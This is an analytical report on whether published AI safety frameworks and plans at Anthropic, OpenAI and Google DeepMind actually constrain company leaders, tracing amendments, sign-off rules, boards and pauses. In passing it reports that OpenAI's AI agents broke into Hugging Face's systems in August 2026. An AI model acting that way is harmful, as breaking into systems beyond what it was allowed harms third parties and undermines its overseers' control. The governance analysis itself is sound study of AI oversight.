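# Do AI company safety documents bind the companies' leaders?

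## What the documents are and what it would mean for them to bind

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents about how they will handle the dangers of their own models. This report uses "safety document" to mean either a safety framework or a safety plan. A safety framework is a policy that specifies the safeguards required when a model has dangerous capabilities. A safety plan describes how a company or its researchers intend to make advanced AI safe, but it doesn't have to include rules for deciding what to release.

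METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks include provisions for revising them, but only nine state conditions under which the company would halt a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Some companies' frameworks therefore contain little that could restrain their leaders.

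OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a typical form of rule, "if the model can do X, safeguard Y comes first". It sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI must then put protections against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company. If a model reaches Critical, for instance because it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These rules still require judgement, because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and somebody has to decide whether they do.

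Safety plans differ. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward program. The company set a deadline of January 2027, said it was moderately confident of meeting it, and reported success in October 2026. No model release depended on the goal, so missing it would not have delayed one.

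A plan can still require leaders to give something up. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling AI smarter than humans, it pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team. Salib (2024) points out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that computing power is the company's main expense. We can therefore test whether a document binds leaders by looking at the company's budget as well as its launch dates.

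The distinction between frameworks and plans has also become less clear. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi described the policy's February 2026 version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because Anthropic can change it at any time.

### Binding, and the six questions about authority

A safety document binds leadership if it makes leadership act against its preference, or face real consequences for not doing so. Leadership means the chief executive and the executives who make the final decisions on training, release and budget, but not the board of directors. Their preference is what they would have chosen without the document.

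When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, a board member said the new system involved more flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. This worked because the crew controlled the ropes. A company rule can bind a chief executive in a similar way if someone else can refuse to undo it, or if undoing it is expensive.

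This definition requires more than influence. A framework may persuade executives, or prompt engineers to start on safeguards early, and both effects could matter a great deal for safety without anyone having acted against a preference. Zvi argues that a company that goes back on a promise suffers some harm even when it had good reason to, and that the amount of harm depends on circumstances. A few days of bad press that leadership shrugs off would not count as "real" under the definition, but losing staff, customers or a lawsuit might.

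Whether a document can bind depends on how a company divides authority, and six questions separate the parts.

- Who writes it? The authors choose the thresholds, and a vague threshold leaves later decision-makers more room.
- Who advises? A model usually needs sign-off, meaning approval before training continues or release goes ahead. Sign-off is advisory if someone else can ignore it.
- Who decides? This is whoever gives the final yes or no.
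- Who can reverse the decision? A board or committee may have the right to overturn what leadership has decided, though the right is worth little if the body learns of the decision too late.
- Who can amend the document? An executive who can both decide on a release and rewrite the rules for it need never break them.
- Who can enforce it? Enforcement means imposing a cost for a breach, as a court, a regulator, a contract partner or a board willing to dismiss the chief executive could do.

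Published descriptions tend to use words like "oversight" for both a power to stop and a power to recommend. The difference is large, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole proposal on it. Five bodies come up repeatedly in attempts to answer the six questions.

- The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is OpenAI's internal, cross-functional group that reviews evidence of risk and, in the words of OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), makes "recommendations to leadership".
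- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI announced in May 2024, is the board-level committee that oversees the company's safety decisions.
- The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the Anthropic executive responsible for carrying out the RSP. In February 2026 this was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its board. Since April 2026 it can also request outside review of the company's reports on risk, according to Anthropic (2026).
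- The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed releases in the GPT-4 period.

### Three views of what the documents do

The companies say the documents govern their leaders. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it will not deploy very capable models until it has built the safeguards. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that under tighter requirements, staff whose training runs fell short could not proceed until they met them (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Anthropic's chief executive claims more broadly that his company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the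 Frontier, Part 2*).

The companies can also point to formal adoption. In 2023 Anthropic stated, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that its board had approved the RSP and would have to approve any changes after consulting the trust. Perhaps the most persuasive detail on this side is a small one. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. A company that regarded the text as decoration would have had little reason to count the days. (Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, which supporters of a different view will also notice.)

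Critics and some former staff think the documents state what safety staff want, and that leadership may ignore them. Salib, a law professor, made this case after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after creating it. Jan Leike, one of the team's heads, had resigned, writing that the team had been "struggling for compute". Salib doubts the innocent explanation that the team had become unnecessary and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, because they had the skills to move to equally well-paid work on making AI more capable. He also argues that even if OpenAI had sincerely changed its mind about the danger, this would not excuse dissolving the team ten months after the company had treated its own work as an existential threat.

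His argument is strong on the pledge but weaker on frameworks, because the 20 percent pledged to Superalignment was a plan with no rule about releasing models. Critics can still find support in OpenAI's framework, which specifies that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster".

On the remaining view, a safety document is leadership's current policy. Executives follow it, often sincerely, while they agree with it, and it binds them only when an outsider can enforce it. Anthropic calls the RSP a "voluntary framework". When the company dropped its promise to pause if it thought its models unsafe, Kaplan said it had hoped that unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had happened. The company reasoned that withholding its own models does little good while competitors release dangerous ones. Transformer's *The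 end of voluntary pauses* accepted this reasoning and concluded that voluntary commitments do not work, leaving a case for measures "that can't so easily be discarded". California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, is a step toward such measures because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

This view may underrate the board. Directors sit inside the company but don't report to the chief executive, so they could in principle enforce a document without outside help. People disagree about whether they would. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* predicted that the trust would not be a meaningful check in practice.

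These positions imply different outcomes when a rule would block a launch. If the documents govern, leadership waits or faces consequences for refusing to. If they only record what staff want, leadership launches anyway. If they are current policy, leadership changes the text first and then launches, and nobody can point to a breach. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite looks most like the third case, although it alone does not show that the old text would have held back any particular model.

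### Which decisions test a document

Most decisions don't show which of these views is correct. Suppose leadership wants either to release a model or to wait, and the document either permits release or requires waiting.

| | Document permits release | Document requires waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership wants to ship | The model ships. No conflict. | Conflict. The only test of binding. |
| Leadership wants to wait | The model waits by leadership's choice. | The model waits, and would have waited anyway. |

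The bottom row is the easiest to misread. Frameworks permit releases but never require them, and in April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause development even where the RSP does not require it. A pause can therefore be costly, public and sincere without being evidence about the document. At the end of November 2026, for example, Amodei announced an extra six weeks of work on each new model before large-scale training. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The decision is evidence about what Amodei wants, and would be evidence about the RSP only if he had wanted to go ahead and the policy had stopped him.

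Even the top right cell is hard to observe, because leadership can move a case out of it before anyone outside notices, either by amending the document or by finding that the model has not reached the threshold. Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of the RSP concept, defended the 2026 rewrite partly because the old commitments created pressure to underplay a model's capability in internal assessments. If he is right, a strict rule can distort the measurements that trigger it. This is easier when the assessments rely on judgment, and Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

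To place a decision in the table, an outsider needs to know what leadership wanted, and executives have an incentive to present a delay as principled. When Amodei listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, he conceded that one could suggest ulterior motives for each. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations, including some the public could not easily see, forced the company's decision.

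The outsider also needs to know what the rule required that day, which depends on test results that mostly stay inside the company. Giving outsiders access only partly solves this problem. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff for METR's November 2026 report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Co-founder Sam McCandlish then acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and had made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

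OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 illustrate the difficulty. The company suspended some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. It had concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, where the 2025 framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. So the document probably required OpenAI to wait. But its leaders had just had to explain the Hugging Face breach, which gave them their own reasons to stop. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that they were also rewriting the framework at the time. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the pauses belong in the top right or the bottom right cell.

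A document that binds leaders effectively might produce no visible conflicts, because nobody proposes a launch that the rules would block. OpenAI, for example, commits to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. If staff do this in time, no conflict with the launch date arises. A lack of recorded conflicts is therefore only weak evidence about whether a document binds.

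### What each kind of evidence can show

Records of authorship and amendment show whose views went into a document and how easily leadership can change it. Written sign-off rules show who holds formal power, but not whether anyone would use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop as a claim rather than a fact until someone has used or tested it. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 is valuable evidence because the directors used the strongest formal power they had. The evidence is limited, though, because the board acted on a lack of trust in Altman and no release rule was at stake.

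Departing staff can report what leadership wanted, which outsiders most often don't know. But they are also parties to the dispute and may have seen only part of it. Only recorded decisions could show a case from the top right cell in full, and only if the record covers both the rule and leadership's preference. Outside studies can compare many companies on the same questions, but they rely mostly on published text. Laws and contracts bear on the second half of the definition because a court, regulator or partner can respond to a breach with consequences that leadership did not choose and cannot cancel by editing its own policy.

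## Who writes the documents, who adopts them and who can change them

Some safety documents are published under a single researcher's name and others under the company's. The difference matters because few people can make commitments on a company's behalf, and the researchers who study the risks most closely usually can't.

### Bylines and adoption

In 2024, Sam Bowman, then head of a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, an essay on what a developer like Anthropic would have to achieve for very advanced AI to go well. He offered it as his own view, shaped by conversations with colleagues, and told readers that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic. Readers therefore can't use the essay to hold Anthropic to the list, though they can ask Bowman to explain any change in his views.

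Having more authors, or more senior ones, doesn't change this much. About thirty people, including company co-founder Shane Legg, wrote Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper outlines research on preventing misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Other researchers can hold the authors to it by checking whether the research gets done and works. The company put its rules on dangerous capabilities in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework.

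Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote the July 2023 announcement of the team, but OpenAI published it as the company's plan, including a pledge of a fifth of its computing power. Team heads can commit their own time and much of what their staff work on. Company leadership allocates computing power, so the pledge would hold only as long as leadership supported it.

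A company that adopts a policy in its own name can give its staff instructions. Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but the policy gave the public no way to enforce that commitment. Employees can do somewhat more. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose a recipient who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Essays and research papers have no such reporting channels, board updates or outside checks.

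OpenAI (2023) also issued its first Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta", in its own name. The framework required a dedicated team to send monthly reports on risk to the SAG, leadership and the board. OpenAI described its board as overseeing how leadership carried out the framework, whereas Anthropic reported that its board had approved the RSP itself.

Chief executives can make a company do what they write, at least while they hold the job. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future", which was credited to Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The essay proposed two principles for the whole industry. Superintelligence should exceed people only within limits, which could loosen as safety techniques improve, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate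 safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Its strongest statement was that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

It is hard to say to whom this proposal commits OpenAI. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The most concrete promise was to keep publishing OpenAI's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Diario TI noted that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

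A statement like this describes what leadership prefers. It can't bind leaders while they still hold that preference, though it could make a later change of mind more embarrassing. OpenAI's leaders have published such statements before. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* covered an earlier post in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted the public to set the limits on powerful AI democratically. Altman also put his own name to *Our principles* (2026). Both the early post and the November one favored letting society decide how far AI should go, but neither included a procedure for society to overrule OpenAI.

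### Who must approve a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need its agreement. The trust has more influence over the directors who vote, because it can appoint a majority of the board. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* listed the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke among the trust's members. The company must publish the new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

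OpenAI's first framework had a longer process for changing its text. Any team that wanted a change would write a case with the proposed wording and the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would assess the case, and its chair would forward it to leadership with suggested next steps. The chief executive or a designee would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership also appointed the SAG's members and chair. The 2025 framework has a similar process, in which proposed changes go from the SAG to leadership.

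Anthropic's board must approve amendments to the RSP, whereas an amendment to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework stands once leadership has approved it, unless the board steps in. A distracted or divided board therefore tends to leave the old text in force at Anthropic and the new text in force at OpenAI.

Google DeepMind's arrangements are less clear. In the February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, the company asked its AGI Safety Council to periodically review how it implements the framework, which is different from giving the council power to approve amendments. The company also warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition lets leadership do less than the framework describes without amending it.

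### The Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Creates safety levels and a pledge to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces prespecified tests with a broader case about capabilities; tests less often; adds a threshold for AI research |
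| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the list of attackers that security must withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the pledge to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the LTBT request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
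| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research; narrows staff access to unredacted reports |

The original policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each level of capability required a matching set of protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

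Version 2.0 kept that commitment but loosened many of the related rules. Anthropic had planned for its board to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance, but decided that its best tests changed too often for this to be practical. Instead, it required staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. It also removed a rule about how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and another requiring a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the danger point. It wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict such a buffer with confidence.

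At the same time, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, which is useful evidence of how the policy gets amended. The company listed four places where it had not fully followed the policy as written. Besides the evaluations that ran three days late, it had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, had left basic techniques out of some evaluations, and had not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold buffer. In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the policy's wording. Each change is defensible, since the deadline did encourage rushed work and nobody could measure the buffer well. But each time, Anthropic departed from the rule and then moved the rule closer to what it had done. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this itself.

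The timing of version 2.2 was more awkward, because Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before first having to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were capable of theft. That may well be correct.

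#### How version 3.0 replaced the pledge to pause

In the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic separated what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which describe what would keep catastrophic risk low. In the old policy, which combined the two, Anthropic pledged to meet the equivalent of those recommendations alone if necessary. It now treats them as a goal, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

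An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. First, if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model (one past the threshold for automated AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

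In both cases the duty applies only if Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, which it acknowledged it will often lack. Under the old policy, the duty depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, so uncertainty about competitors made no difference. Now that uncertainty usually means Anthropic has no duty to delay, and any pause the policy doesn't require is up to leadership.

Under the amendment rule, the board had to approve this change. Anthropic's main reason for it was that one company holding back does little good while its competitors carry on. It also argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Finally, it said that a fixed list of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid" when nobody yet knew which ones would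 work.

The argument is serious, although Anthropic conceded that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic removed the pledge because it expected a conflict, before anyone had seen what it would lose by keeping the pledge. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. According to Zvi, Calvin objected that version 3 gives up unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Critics had made a related point about the first version, which required a pause only until Anthropic revised it.

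The disagreement is partly about what a lone pause would achieve, which nobody has tested. Anthropic's reasoning holds if competitors would take the pausing company's customers and carry on, but if a costly pause by a leading company would push governments to act or make rivals more cautious, the old pledge was worth keeping because it was unconditional. Another problem arises when several companies reason the same way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written competitors' behaviour into their frameworks by early 2025, so after February 2026 each of the three companies could cite the others to explain why a safeguard no longer applied. Anthropic's preferred answer is for third parties to judge every developer's safety case, ideally through regulation.

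The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Both the board and the LTBT must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

#### The threshold for automated research

Later amendments matter most when they affect the threshold for automated AI research, because the remaining duties to delay depend on it. In version 3.0, Anthropic described this threshold as AI that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI capabilities overall. In version 3.1, the company chose the second meaning. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because doubling research input doesn't necessarily double progress.

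Version 3.4 addressed a further case, in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but another factor, such as a chip shortage, slows it enough to keep the overall rate flat. Anthropic decided this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue without speeding up. It said the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

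These clarifications may be right, but both settled an open question in a way that makes crossing a threshold less likely. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

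Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that five days later Anthropic told US securities regulators it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the determination concerns where the research is heading.

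So the wording did not stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold crossed, which counts against the most cynical reading of the amendments. But the consequences are much lighter than they would have been under the 2025 policy. That policy had a roughly similar threshold, for AI that could dramatically accelerate AI development, and called for ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had not finished defining. Without those protections, the company would have had to amend the policy or stop. Under version 3.4, a model that crosses the threshold triggers a full outside review if Anthropic heavily redacts the Risk Report that covers it, and a delay only if one of the two competitor scenarios applies.

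### The second Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made its largest published revision in April 2025. Under the 2023 framework, staff were to score each model for risk, add safeguards, and then run the same tests again. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these maximum scores with the "sufficiently minimize" test. The old rule also left room for judgement, because people had to interpret the tests, but an outsider could compare a published score with a published maximum.

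OpenAI also changed the list of dangers. In 2023 it tracked persuasion, and a model as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a whole country would have scored "high", which ruled out release until safeguards brought the score down. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework, so a very persuasive model would no longer trigger a rule about release. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with several kinds of autonomous behaviour, into a category for further research. OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on risks that met five criteria, including being measurable and severe.

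OpenAI also made some requirements more demanding. It introduced separate reports on whether safeguards work, which the SAG reviews before making a recommendation. It also put conditions on the clause that lets it relax its requirements when a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The company must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions slow leadership down a little, although OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. By August 2026, it was rewriting the framework again.

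### Whether a rule its subject can rewrite can bind

If leaders can amend a safety framework before it delays a launch, they never have to follow it against their wishes. On this argument, the framework can't bind them, however strict its wording.

The argument is too strong for Anthropic, where the chief executive and the RSO need the approval of a majority of directors to amend the RSP. The LTBT can choose most of the directors. This check matters only if the board would sometimes refuse an amendment. The change log doesn't show whether it would, because it lists only the amendments that passed. The log would look the same whether the board approved everything or leadership never proposed changes it expected the board to reject. The argument is more accurate for OpenAI, where leadership decides on amendments and the board has to act to undo them.

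Defenders of open amendment can also point out that the changes are public. Anyone can compare Anthropic's nine versions and see that it dropped the promise to define tests in advance, or that since July 2026 it has had to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff. The company also archives the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. When it completes or significantly changes a goal, it keeps the original wording, the target date and how confident it was of success. It has also promised to try to avoid lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it. Leaders who know that critics will compare the old and new text have a reason to make fewer changes, or at least to prepare an explanation.

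The strength of that reason depends on the consequences of changing a document, which so far look modest. The visible consequence of version 3.0 was criticism from people such as Calvin and Zvi, which leaders can ignore. Timing also matters. Rewriting a pledge months before it would stop a launch, with a general argument about competition, is much easier to defend than rewriting it that same week, which would look terrible. Leaders who see a conflict coming therefore have good reason to amend early.

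If a model turns out, days before release, to be more dangerous than anyone expected, Anthropic's leaders would have to persuade the board to change the policy quickly and then publish the change beside the old wording. A rule of this kind could delay them for days or weeks, perhaps long enough for someone to object. A compulsory gap between publishing an amendment and applying it would lengthen the delay, but Anthropic's policy has none. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, when the old rule no longer applies.

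## What the documents say about who decides

Leaders who can't amend a safety framework in time for a launch must work with the existing text, including its rules on who approves a release. OpenAI's rules are in Appendix B of its second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August 2026 and said it would involve outside organisations. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows the old framework still in use on 1 September, when the company classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include a replacement. Anthropic updated its text more recently, with version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) taking effect on 8 July.

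### From test results to a release at OpenAI

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities on every model the framework covers. For each test, they choose in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. The SAG also considers how reliable the tests were and other evidence, so a high score alone doesn't determine its decision.

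If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or, if it finds them inadequate, propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

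GPT-5 went through this process in 2025. The SAG concluded that the "Thinking" version had reached the High threshold, and OpenAI's preparedness team compiled the Safeguards Report, according to a comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team in July 2026. The framework doesn't assign the reports to a particular team, so it doesn't show who writes them now.

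The SAG sends its recommendations to leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, who can "approve or reject" them. Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part.

If OpenAI's chief executive released a model at the High level after the SAG found its safeguards inadequate, the chief executive could claim to have followed the framework, and the text would mostly support the claim. OpenAI must not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One could argue that this rule forbids the release, because the SAG is responsible for assessing safeguards. But Appendix B gives leadership all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

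OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles some questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. These powers can't stop a launch, but they can make overruling the group more awkward, because OpenAI has to document the group's decisions and the reasons for them.

### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2026

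When OpenAI issued its first framework in December 2023, it wrote that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would review all reports and send them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors", as ETV Bharat reported. Leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI said the group was meant to prepare both for the safety decisions they would face.

The 2025 framework keeps the board's power to reverse a decision and adds the power to order a different course of action. But it drops the requirement to send every report to the board at the same time as to leadership. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) instead gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The committee might still see as much as before, but that depends more on directors asking, and they may not know when to ask.

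OpenAI's language was looser again in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The paper divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC.

Read literally, "may" makes the involvement of both bodies optional, whereas Appendix B makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. A more innocent explanation is that the new reviews include many decisions that the 2025 framework never sent to the SAG, so the group would see only some of them. The wording also comes from a blog post, which doesn't amend the framework. It would matter much more if OpenAI carried it into the rewritten framework, because the SAG would then lose its guaranteed role in release decisions.

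### The committee above OpenAI's executives

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Its other members included the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, alongside people who worked for him.

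The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's procedures and recommended, among other things, independent governance for safety and security. OpenAI adopted the recommendations that September. Altman left the committee, which gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. By then the committee had reviewed the criteria and test results OpenAI used to judge whether its o1 model was fit for launch.

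The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the strongest safety body at OpenAI, although Appendix B gives the board, not the committee, the power to reverse a decision. The committee also has legal duties under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general.

The board's independence also matters. The SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* found that nine of the 11 members of the foundation's board in autumn 2026 also sat on the board of the for-profit company. It gave this as a reason to doubt that the foundation would put its mission ahead of profit. Because of the overlap, most of the people who could reverse a launch also have duties to investors who might benefit from it, though this doesn't make the directors subordinate to Altman.

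### Shared decisions at Anthropic

According to the Future of Life Institute, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided whether to go ahead with a model, based on whether its risks and safeguards were acceptable under the AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed approving training and deployment decisions among the RSO's duties.

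The RSO alone can therefore hold back a model that needs both approvals, which OpenAI's SAG can't do. It is less clear how the pair would settle a disagreement. The RSO is also an executive with other responsibilities. Jared Kaplan, who held the post in February 2026, was also chief scientist, so his work included making the models more capable. But as a co-founder, he could probably refuse the chief executive more easily than a junior safety manager could.

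Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO also had to share their decision, and the material behind it, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before going ahead. The Future of Life Institute describes this as escalation, but the policy did not give either body a vote on the decision. Notice is still valuable because it gives the board a chance to intervene before the model is released.

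In the third version of the policy, Anthropic gave the trust more influence over the evidence, through its powers over the company's Risk Reports and outside reviews of them. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has also had to brief the trust regularly.

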